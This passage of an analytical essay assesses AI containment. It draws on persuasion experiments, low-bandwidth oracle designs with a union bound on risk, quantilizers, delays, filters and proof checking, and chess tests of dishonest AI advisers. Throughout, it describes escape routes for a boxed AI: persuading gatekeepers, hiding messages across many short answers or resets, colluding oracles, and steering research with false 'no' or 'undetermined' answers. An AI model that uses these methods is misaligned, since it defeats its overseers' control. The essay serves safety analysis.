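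Two other studies narrowed the channel by removing the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. Conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The single message therefore kept about 70% of the effect for GPT-4o and two thirds for GPT-4.5, similar to the share kept by the slow, short conversations in the later study.

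Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cut the AI's output much further, to a single line. Students answered two-choice questions about science and logic, and an AI then disputed the correct answer each student was most sure of. The students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. After a conversation of up to five minutes with the AI, 42% switched to the wrong answer. Other students saw only one line from the AI, stating that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them switched.

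That line carries a single bit and contains no argument. Some students might have switched without any advice, but by a formula the researchers used in their first experiment, a person with 95% confidence would switch by chance only 2.5% of the time. Most of the 17% seem to have deferred to the AI just because it disagreed with them. A tight cap can remove the arguments from an answer, but people may still give the answer too much weight.

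*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concluded from the role-play games that an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations. The experiments support this rule to the extent that conversation persuades people better than a single message from the same model, but they also show that one-way messages persuade people quite well.

### Why shorter messages persuade less

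The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

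The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had found similar results. They tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Keeping gatekeepers anonymous, a precaution suggested by the role-play games, therefore looks less valuable against current models, though a more capable system might make better use of information about them.

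A model's size mattered less than how it was trained. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had it choose among at least a dozen drafts at each turn. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. Operators therefore can't assume that a small boxed model will be unpersuasive.

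More persuasive AI was also less accurate. In fact-checking, 62% of the claims by the newer GPT-4o were rated accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly double the average. The errors seem to be a by-product, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up facts. Listeners don't notice the errors, however. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

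The number of claims may not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. In their conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while urging people to do something specific, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. This correlation may arise because the AI urged action mainly on people who already agreed. If it is partly causal, though, it matters for boxed AIs, because urging someone to act takes very few words.

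If people can't detect false claims, operators might try restricting the AI to true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version did much the same. An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the decrease nearly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory, but the increase was smaller even when it argued for the theory as instructed. The remaining increase came largely from true statements that the model selected or presented misleadingly.

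The same instruction would be a poor safeguard for a box because it works only if the AI obeys, whereas a delay or a hard limit on length doesn't depend on the AI's obedience. Models already vary widely in how far they obey. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and lowered belief by 14.

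### Does trust wear off?

A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every day might learn its tricks. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a quiz experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people toward a right or a wrong answer on each of ten questions. Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave about four by the end. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before.

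Those people knew the answer, so they could tell that Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested students who could find out only if someone told them. Each student discussed five questions with an AI that was either right or wrong about all of the first four, and then argued for a wrong answer on the fifth. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of them on the last question, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. When they never learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

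Neither result is reassuring for a gatekeeper. People will presumably ask an oracle questions they can't answer themselves, and if they can't check its replies, experience won't teach them to distrust it. If they can check its replies and always find them correct, they are in the same position as the students who most often believed a false answer. An AI could put them in that position by answering honestly until it had something to gain from lying.

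### From changing an opinion to getting released

A 14-point shift in opinion doesn't mean a 14% chance that a gatekeeper would release the AI. The participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by changing their minds and hadn't been trained to resist persuasion. A gatekeeper knows in advance what the AI may ask them to do and has instructions to refuse.

It is also easier to change people's beliefs than to change actions they have to answer for. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. Claude raised private belief by 23 points, but the share willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. A gatekeeper who must explain a release to colleagues may be similarly cautious. The donations show that AI can get people to act,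 but participants could lose at most £1.

None of these experiments had a boxed AI ask a trained gatekeeper for release. The closest is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 120 people. Participants made four decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Granting that permission is similar to connecting a boxed AI to a network. Across the four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal got the decision it sought 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker AI watched the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, this fell to 30.4%. In the file-access scenario, the warnings lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points.

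The 65.4% overstates the AI's influence because some people would have made the same choice anyway, and the study had no comparison group that decided without an adviser. Participants were also not told that the access was forbidden. The effect of the warnings is better supported because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups. But when the adviser was honest, people who received warnings were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision.

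Having one language model play the boxed AI and another the gatekeeper would be cheaper than using people, but it would be weak evidence about human gatekeepers. Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of broadly similar simulations, with models in place of the users. The AI achieved its hidden goal in 34.7% of simulations without warnings and 12.3% of those with them. But when they compared simulated users with real ones in the same four scenarios, no single model predicted people's decisions well.

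Training people also seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model in an exercise about how such models learn had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being persuaded, that means a chance of about 37%.

Such reductions are worth having, but they only postpone the risk from repeated attempts. If training and warnings halved a 1% chance of release per conversation, release would become more likely than not after 139 conversations instead of 69. It also doesn't help much that persuasion fades over time, because a gatekeeper who changes their mind months after releasing an AI can't undo the release. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

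Limiting speed and length reduced the effect on opinions by 30%, but nobody has measured whether it would reduce the chance of release by as much. The limit may help less against a superintelligence. The models in these experiments seem to owe much of their lead to how much they write, which the limit restricts. A system that was better at finding the sentence most likely to persuade a particular gatekeeper would lose less, and 55 words is enough for a bribe or a threat.

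## How much can an AI do with only a few permitted answers?

Several writers have proposed that a boxed AI should only choose among answers that people fixed beforehand, because a bare "yes" leaves no room for a bribe or a threat. The operators can then count every message the AI could send, and this count limits how much more dangerous a hostile AI's choice can be than a random one. The limit is reassuring for one short answer, but it doubles with each additional "yes" or "no".

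### Fixing the answers in advance

The simplest version is the 2012 list of three permitted answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The third lets the oracle answer truthfully when a question has no settled answer, but it also widens the channel. It raises the number of possible sequences of twenty answers from about a million to about 3.5 billion.

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity*, published in January 2012, grades the limits more finely, from unrestricted conversation down to no communication at all. He settles on an intermediate level at which people ask only "safe questions", which a human could answer without a superintelligence's help. For example, a scientist might have two candidate cures for cancer that she thinks equally likely to work, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and ask the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it is hard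 to hide anything in it. Yampolskiy also suggests that a group of experts could review the question beforehand.

The example works because even the worst answer does limited harm. If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who tosses a coin finds it after 4.5 years on average. Good advice cuts this to three years, and malicious advice lengthens it to six. Yampolskiy argues that the AI only speeds up the process and doesn't change the outcome, though this isn't quite true for patients who die in the meantime. It is less clear how many valuable questions have this form, because somebody must already have thought of both cures, and much of what people would want from a superintelligence is new ideas.

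Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise the approach to a list L of any length and call the design a low-bandwidth oracle. The operators can write out the permitted answers, such as the names of 32 companies, and make sure that none could lead to the oracle's release. If they want the oracle to be free to express anything, they can instead estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permit every message shorter than K. Either way, the oracle can no longer choose e, the output that releases it in the escape model, and has to choose the best answer in L.

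Suppose the shortest dangerous message has six bits, so the operators allow messages of up to five. There are 63 of these, counting the empty one, because 32 have the full length and 31 are shorter. An oracle that can choose the length as well as the content can therefore convey almost six bits of information. The operators can avoid this by requiring every message to be exactly five bits long.

A harder problem is that most of an answer's meaning comes from the question. Answering "yes" to "Is 91 a prime number?" is wrong but harmless. The same answer could be disastrous if a gatekeeper asks, "If I connect you to the internet, will you cure my daughter?", because the gatekeeper has already worked out the bribe and the AI only has to accept. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K, and an estimate that holds for one kind of question may fail for another.

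### Why only the current episode may count

An oracle can still use a permitted answer as part of a longer plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the oracle maximises only the reward for its next answer. Suppose the investment fund's oracle scores 0.7 on average when the 32 companies are hard to rank and 0.9 when they are easy. One week, naming the worst company would embarrass the fund into asking only easy questions from then on. An oracle that maximises its total reward would name that company, because it would lose 0.7 that week but gain 0.2 in every later week, and its total would be higher after four of them. An oracle that counts only the current week's reward would gain nothing by doing this.

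Resetting the AI after each question, as the 2012 proposals also suggested, erases its memory but does not replace an episodic reward, which removes its reason to care what happens later. An oracle with long-term goals and no memory could still give the answer that helps its successors, and it might work out from the current question what its predecessors had been doing. Whether training can produce an AI that really cares only about the current episode is a separate problem.

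### A bound on the risk

The union bound, a standard rule of probability, can be used to put a figure on how the danger grows with the length of the list, which Armstrong and O'Rourke don't do. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

Take a question and a list L with |L| answers. For each answer a, let d(a) be the probability that disaster follows if the operators receive a. Now suppose somebody secretly replaces the oracle with a random number generator that picks each answer equally often. The probability of disaster is then the average,

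p = (1/|L|) × Σ d(a),

where the sum runs over every answer in L. Multiplying both sides by |L| gives Σ d(a) = |L| × p. An adversary can do no worse to the operators than send the answer with the highest d(a). Since none of the terms is negative, the highest one can't exceed their sum. Therefore

probability of disaster from the worst answer ≤ |L| × p,

which is 2^k × p for a list of k bits.

The same limit holds even if the AI knows everything the operators don't. If the list names 32 machines, for example, the AI may know which one has a fatal flaw and recommend it. Such an AI can cause a disaster whenever at least one answer in L would be disastrous, and by the union bound, the chance of this is also at most Σ d(a).

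If p is one in a million, a single yes-or-no answer carries a risk of at most two in a million, however clever or hostile the AI is. Several answers count as one long answer, and the number of possible sequences replaces |L|. This holds even if the operators choose each question based on earlier replies, because twenty yes-or-no answers still form only 2^20 sequences. Each row of the table is based on a one-in-a-million probability of disaster if all the answers were random.

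| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" or "no" | 2 | 2 in a million |
| One "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 3 in a million |
| One company out of 32 | 32 | 32 in a million |
| Ten answers of "yes" or "no" | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| Ten answers from the three-word list | 59,049 | about 6% |
| Fifteen answers of "yes" or "no" | 32,768 | about 3% |
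| Twenty answers of "yes" or "no" | 1,048,576 | no guarantee |

In the last row, the formula gives 1.05, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. For the messages of about 2,600 bits that the slowed-down AI persuaders sent, p would have to be below one in 10^782 for the bound to guarantee anything.

When a bound is above 1, counting the answers can't rule out disaster, though disaster may still be unlikely. The true risk comes close to the bound when nearly all the danger lies in a single sequence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, compares the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. In a heap of a million, somebody picking at random would find the rotten apple once in a million tries, but somebody who was looking for it and could recognise it would find it every time. If all the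 apples were equally bad, the adversary would gain nothing by choosing.

### The same factor in quantilizers

A very similar bound appears in work on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to AIs that maximise expected utility. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the design. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. Taylor showed that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of picking from the ordinary distribution. The limit is therefore 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%.

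*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the step behind this result. If an action has probability D(a) under the ordinary distribution, a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of actions picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. An oracle that picks the best of 32 answers is an extreme quantilizer. Its ordinary distribution is a random choice, which gives each answer a probability of 1/32. The oracle takes only the top 1/32 of the list, so 1/q is 32, the factor in the union bound.

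Ten bits let an oracle point to the best of 1,024 plans, which could be far better than a plan chosen at random. But if operators double the length of the list in the hope of a better plan, they also double the factor by which a hostile oracle can raise the risk.

The measure that an AI maximises may leave out some of what its designers care about. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers holds only if there is a limit to how good the missing part can be. Without that limit, a rare, extremely good outcome could cancel out a rare catastrophe in the average, and the ordinary actions would look safer than they were. The union bound doesn't need this condition because it adds probabilities of disaster, which can't be negative and so can't cancel out.

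Carey also tested quantilizers, trained on recorded human play, in three simple games where the visible score differed from what the designer wanted. An AI that maximised the visible score exploited this difference in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of the humans only in a game with a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one to which the guarantee applied. These results suggest that a bound on the worst case is a poor guide to how useful a restricted system will be.

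### What the bound assumes

The bound compares the AI with a random generator, and the comparison is valid only if people react to both in the same way. If operators know that an answer is random, they will ignore it, and p will be practically zero however high the risk from an answer they believe. So p has to be the risk from a random answer that everybody believes came from the oracle.

This risk rises as people come to trust the oracle, since they may act immediately on a "yes" that they would have checked in the first week. One bit can already influence people strongly, as it did with the students who abandoned a correct answer after a single contrary line.

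Nobody could measure such a small p directly. Even if the operators could safely substitute random answers, they would need about three million trials without a disaster to be 95% sure that p was below one in a million. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar difficulty about estimating the expected error of quantilizers and choosing an acceptable level of risk. In practice, people would have to judge what might follow from each answer, which they can do for 32 answers but hardly for a million sequences.

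The count must also include everything the operators can observe, not just the words. If an oracle can choose in which of 60 seconds to answer "yes" or "no", it can send any of 120 messages.

### Two oracles and one ten-bit answer

The two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer choose from a list of 32 safe halves, but the operators read the halves as a pair, and there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the list L and the set of pairs L × L, and point out that L × L can contain a dangerous message even if L doesn't.

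Suppose the ten-bit message 1011001101 would get both oracles released. The first oracle sends 10110 and the second sends 01101. Neither half does anything alone, and the oracles don't need to communicate if each can work out the full message. Two copies of the same system would be especially likely to choose the same message.

Whether the oracles collude depends on the rewards. Suppose each oracle gets an expected reward of 0.8 if both are honest, 1 if they send the dangerous message together, and nothing if only one of them tries, because the combined answer is then wrong. If an oracle thinks the other will collude with probability c, its expected reward is c for sending its half of the dangerous message and 0.8 × (1 − c) for honesty. Collusion has the higher expected reward when c is above about 44%. If release brings a reward of 10 instead of 1, that threshold falls to about 7%.

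The operators can remove the problem by checking the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. Suppose they are looking for one faulty part among 1,024, arranged in 32 racks of 32. The first oracle names a rack. Engineers test the rack as a whole, confirm that it contains the fault, reward the oracle and shut it down. The second oracle names a part only after that. The first oracle's reward no longer depends on what the second one says, so it does best to name the right rack. Because only one rack is right, an oracle that has to pass the test also can't use its choice of rack to hide a message.

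The method doesn't work for a safe with a ten-bit combination, because the engineers can't check the first five bits without the other five. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

Checking the risk before each question makes the bound much tighter. Suppose that before each of twenty yes-or-no questions, whatever the earlier answers were, the operators can establish that a random reply would carry a risk of at most one in a million. Each real reply then carries a risk of at most two in a million, and the total is at most 40 in a million. Without the checks, the factor of two doubles with every further reply and exceeds a million by the twentieth. Quantilizers have a related weakness, since MIRI reports that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games.

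### Steering with "no" and "undetermined"

An oracle can do harm with short answers even without a code or an accomplice. Suppose a laboratory has twenty ideas for controlling advanced AI and asks an oracle whether each is worth pursuing. The oracle says "no" to the three that would work. The laboratory drops them, so no experiment reveals the mistake, whereas a false "yes" would have been discovered when the project failed.

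"Undetermined" is even harder to challenge, because nobody can show that the oracle knew the answer. The oracle can influence which projects go ahead by settling some questions and leaving others open, without saying anything people could prove false. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that hard-to-verify answers could serve intricate plans the user doesn't see, and this can happen with one-word answers too.

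The union bound applies to steering, since it holds regardless of how an answer causes harm, but it gives no protection here because p is no longer small. A coin flip would also reject a good idea half the time, so with two permitted answers the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The bound helps only against outcomes that a random answer would very rarely cause.

Operators can use this to test any question before asking it, by considering whether they would accept the consequences if a coin flip secretly decided the answer. Yampolskiy's question about the two cures passes, because the scientist had no better way to choose. The laboratory's question fails if losing a good idea would be a disaster. The gatekeeper's question about a sick daughter fails more clearly, because a coin flip would give "yes" half the time.

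The low-bandwidth design has to rely on its episodic reward to prevent steering. An oracle rewarded only for being right about the current question gains nothing by sabotaging research that might succeed years later. But someone has to check whether it was right, and checking a "no" means pursuing some of the rejected ideas. If the laboratory tried a random tenth of them, it would have about a 27% chance of discovering at least one of the three false rejections.

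The operators also have to decide how much to reward "undetermined". Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "undetermined" scores a fixed amount u. An oracle that is 80% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.8 if it gives that answer, so it will say "undetermined" if u is 0.9 and answer if u is 0.7. It will hardly ever answer if u is close to 1, and it will guess at every yes-or-no question if u is one half or less. If the oracle only maximizes its reward, "undetermined" is therefore an honest report that its confidence is below u.

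### When people widen the channel themselves

A run of "undetermined" answers may also tempt operators to lengthen the list, believing the oracle could help if they let it explain itself. They might do this even if the oracle did not intend it. Each extension could look small compared with the last, but every added bit doubles the bound.

A user can get around the list of permitted answers by asking many questions. Somebody who wants a computer program can ask whether its first bit is 1, then whether its second bit is 1, and so on to the end. A program of 2,500 characters takes 20,000 questions, or less than six hours at one question a second. At the fund's rate of five bits a week, it would take about 77 years. Limiting each answer therefore does little unless the AI is also limited in how many answers it gives in a day or in total.

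This matters for misuse as well as for escape. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* treats access to an oracle as a separate concern, because an oracle is a potentially powerful resource. An oracle that does exactly what its user wants could still spell out a weapon design one bit at a time.

### Which harms remain

A short list of permitted answers does remove many of the ways an AI could cause harm. The AI can't make an argument, describe a reward or build a relationship over several hours. It can't hide a flaw in a design of its own, because it doesn't write designs. If it gives only a few answers, it has very little room for a message to another machine.

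An AI with only a few permitted answers can still give wrong answers that nobody can check, and people may defer to them. It can also give correct answers that people use badly. A single bit is enough for a self-fulfilling prediction, like the one about the founder's startup. Limiting the number of answers doesn't prevent this, so operators also need to choose questions whose answers don't change the outcome.

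Turchin (2021) considers confinement a poor solution by itself but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. He models the best possible box on nuclear power plants, which have several levels of defence. A short list of permitted answers, which works against some dangers and not others, could be one level of such a box and would cost little to build.

Permitting only a few answers limits what people can learn. If the fund's oracle names a company and gives no reasons, the analysts can't look for a mistake in its reasoning, and have to wait a week to find out whether it was right. With a page of reasons, they could check some of the claims straight away, but they would also be reading 20,000 bits that the oracle had chosen.

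## Can answers be made safe by delaying, filtering or checking them?

Operators who want a page of reasons from an oracle can't list every permitted page in advance, but they can delay what the oracle writes, filter it, or check it before anyone acts on it. Most of these measures block one route to harm and leave others open. The strongest is to have a simple program check a formal proof, because people can then rely on the program's result without reading anything the AI wrote. This works only for claims that have a formal proof, and the protection is lost once somebody reads the proof.

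### Four kinds of delay

The simplest timing restriction is a limit on how long the AI runs before it answers. A short run leaves less time to plan an argument or encode a message, but also less time to work on the question. How much an AI can think in a given number of minutes depends on its speed. If it thinks as fast as the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, ten minutes gives it the equivalent of 19 years. Operators could limit the number of computing steps instead, but nobody knows how many steps a superintelligence would need to find a persuasive sentence. A time limit also doesn't prevent an honest forecast from causing the outcome it predicts.

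*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists resetting the AI after each answer among the proposed controls, because an AI that forgets each exchange can't gradually manipulate someone over many answers. According to *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a reset erases what the AI has learned about the person it is talking to, but may not make it much harder for the AI to write a message that would persuade people in general. Operators can also undo a reset by accident, for example by pasting an earlier answer into a new question.

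*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines an oracle, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, that answers only "yes" or "no" and loses its memory after every answer. Häggström concluded that it might in principle still smuggle out a message, but that it was unclear whether this could work in practice. Because the oracle starts in the same state each time, it could settle on the same message each time. If the operators number their questions, it could then send the fourteenth bit of that message when it sees question 14. About half of its answers would be wrong, so the message would be easiest to hide when nobody can check the answers.

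Operators can also shut the AI down before anyone reads its answer. The AI then can't see the reader's reaction or reply to objections, and a reader it has persuaded would have to restart it before releasing it. But the answer itself can still persuade. In the experiments on political opinions, one-way messages had most of the effect of a conversation. The answer could also ask the reader to start another copy of the AI. An AI that cares only about its own reward in the current episode would gain nothing from that, but one with longer-term goals might.

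The last kind of delay makes the reader wait before acting on the answer. The AI-box game has no such wait, and at least one gatekeeper who released the AI regretted it after thinking it over. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. Few operators would wait that long, and much less of the effect may fade in a week. A wait also gives colleagues time to look for mistakes, but they will still miss a flaw that none of them can recognise. Some answers also go out of date. The investment fund's forecast for the coming week is worthless if the analysts have to wait until the week is over to use it.

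### More readers, or a rewritten answer

A filter can be a person who reads each answer and decides whether to pass it on. Having several readers helps only if they all have to agree. Suppose a dangerous answer has a 1% chance of persuading any one reader. If three people judge it independently and all three must approve before anyone acts, the chance that it gets past them is one in a million. If any of the three can act alone, the chance that it persuades at least one of them rises to about 3%.

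Three readers of the same text are hardly independent, though. The 1% might mean that one answer in a hundred would persuade anybody, in which case three readers are no safer than one. Operators can reduce the problem by choosing readers with different backgrounds and having them decide before they talk. This may help against bribes and bad arguments, but it won't help much against a code that none of them can detect.

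A filter can destroy coded messages that depend on exact wording by rewriting the answer in different words. Harmful advice survives because the filter is supposed to preserve the meaning. Filters that check only meaning can also miss hidden signals. In 2025, researchers studying "subliminal learning" found that one model could pick up traits from another model's output even after they had screened that output for any sign of those traits.

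### Comparing several oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that operators could put the same question to several differently built oracles and compare the answers. They argued that oracles that can't communicate would most naturally agree on the truth, because each can work it out separately but can't easily tell which lie the others will choose. With the fund's 32 companies, for example, two oracles that each pick a wrong name at random have only a 1 in 31 chance of agreeing.

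If each oracle can work out which false answer would get them all released, they could agree on that answer instead of the truth. Using different designs makes this less likely only if the designs lead to different goals or different conclusions about what to say, and systems that learned from the same data may have more in common than their builders realise.

The method also gives every oracle a veto if the operators drop disputed answers. Suppose a laboratory asks five oracles which of its ideas for controlling AI would work. One hostile oracle can suppress a good idea just by disagreeing with the other four, because the laboratory then treats the question as unsettled. Adding a sixth oracle would add another possible source of sabotage. A majority vote among the five would remove the veto, but any three oracles that agreed on a lie could get it accepted.

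The operators could instead investigate a random sample of the disputes and penalise the oracles that were wrong. This gives each oracle a reason to answer correctly even when it expects the others to lie. The operators need another way to find the truth, though, so the method suits questions that are difficult but possible to check.

### Reporting one bit about a hidden answer

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a filter that hides the AI's answer and reports only whether the answer passed a test. He assumed the AI was hostile to people but cared most about something its operators controlled, such as whether they pressed a reward button before a punishment button. The operators would ask it for something a program can check, such as a proof of a theorem.

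Christiano considered letting every valid proof through but rejected this because a valid proof could still contain a coded threat. In his scheme, the filter accepts a submission during the first ten minutes and reports "found" or "not found" after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't use the timing of its answer to send a message. The AI can't cause a false "found" either, because the filter checks the proof. It can only lie by withholding a proof, in which case the operators press the punishment button.

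Operators can recover the proof itself by asking enough of these questions, each to a new AI. They ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until an AI finds one. If that happens at 1,000 bits, they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If an AI finds one, they ask for one that begins with 00. If not, the proof must begin with 1, and they try 10. They continue until they have fixed every bit, which gives them the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. No AI picked this proof, so none had a chance to hide a message in it.

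This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also described a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The operators find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, then add random conditions until only one proof meets them all. In the last round the filter lets the whole proof through, but the AI has no choice about which proof to send.

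Christiano suggested using homomorphic encryption for the box, which lets a computer run a program without revealing what the program is doing. The operators would decrypt only the filter's verdict. The known methods were extremely slow, and they would protect against leaks from the hardware but not against misuse of the verdict.

Readers objected that the AIs could cooperate without communicating. If they reason alike, they might all withhold any proof that doesn't fit one longer proof containing a dangerous message. The operators would then reconstruct that proof, one bit at a time. Christiano replied at first that an AI that withholds a proof gets the worst possible outcome for itself, and that later AIs could not make up for it.

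He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". He could not prove that an AI that wanted its reward button pressed would hand over its proof. The AI might suspect, for instance, that it was in a simulation and that the real button would be pressed only if it withheld the proof. Another reader, Wei Dai, suggested that the AIs might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it would lose by doing so.

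If the AIs collude, reporting one bit at a time gives little protection, because the operators ask enough questions for the answers to spell out a long message. Even 80 answers of "found" or "not found" can form 2^80 different sequences, too many for the union bound to guarantee anything. But the proof checking doesn't depend on the AIs' goals, so the final proof is valid whatever else it contains.

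### Chess with dishonest advisers

Most advice doesn't come with a proof, so somebody has to judge it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing how well people and programs can judge advice in chess, where machines already play far better than any human.

In their test, a player faces an opponent of similar strength and receives suggestions from a much stronger oracle. A random draw decides whether the oracle tries to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and would do better to always ignore the oracle than to always obey it. To see whether the advice has any influence, the experimenters could have the player choose a move before hearing the suggestion and then decide whether to change it. They would look for the probability of a friendly oracle below which a good player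 ignores the advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of real oracles than one of 20%.

Even a narrow channel can carry useful advice. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a single well-timed move from a strong chess program raised a weaker program's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Two moves raised it to 0.82. Naming one of 32 legal moves takes only five bits. If an honest suggestion raised a player's average score by 0.2 and a dishonest one lowered it by 0.4, a player who couldn't tell them apart should follow the advice only if the oracle was more than two-thirds likely to be friendly.

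Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when a player can learn from the oracle's record. The player opens two doors, one after the other, with advice from an oracle that knows what is behind them. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A hostile oracle would never point to the large prize, so a player who follows the first suggestion and finds it can trust the next one.

Now suppose that another door hides a trap. The trap goes off only if the player opens that door second, and the player then loses much more than the large prize is worth. A hostile oracle would gain by giving away the prize if that led the player to the trap, so good advice about the first door no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. Operators are in the same position whenever a later answer could do more harm than all the earlier ones did good.

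Few people have played such games. *Deception Chess*, which followed a suggestion by Yudkowsky in 2023, consisted of only two. In each, a weak player took advice from one honest adviser and two liars. The first player beat a computer opponent but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves and paid less attention to who suggested them.

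The liar that the player trusted had given mostly good advice to win his confidence, and the computer played so badly that the game ended before the liar could exploit that trust. This liar had also made up a danger to the queen to discredit a move that the honest adviser supported, but later analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game.

The second player, a beginner whose advisers were stronger than those in the first game, lost. He was short of time and captured a piece on the advice of a dishonest adviser, while the honest one called the move a terrible blunder. He said afterwards that he was sure the dishonest adviser had been lying. Two games are very little evidence, and the gap in skill between these players and their advisers was small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

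Machines have played far more games. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed and voted on each move, choosing from four candidates that ranged from the best move to a very poor one. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that argued for a weak move. The researchers had refined the imposter's methods over many rounds to do more damage and avoid detection. They also trained a much smaller model to read the discussion and estimate how likely each agent was to be the imposter. The table gives the median final position over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers in the group's favour.

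| Group | Final position |
|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Four honest agents, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter | −284.5 |
| The same, with the warning | +145 |
| The same, with the detector's estimates shown before the vote | +30.5 |
| The same, with the detector removing suspects | +262 |

The warning helped when there was an imposter but did harm when there wasn't, because honest agents began accusing one another. Showing them the detector's estimates caused a different problem. In games without an imposter, honest agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave it up 85% of the time after seeing that no teammate looked suspicious, compared with 31% when they saw no estimates. They seem to have taken the lack of suspicion as evidence that the majority was right.

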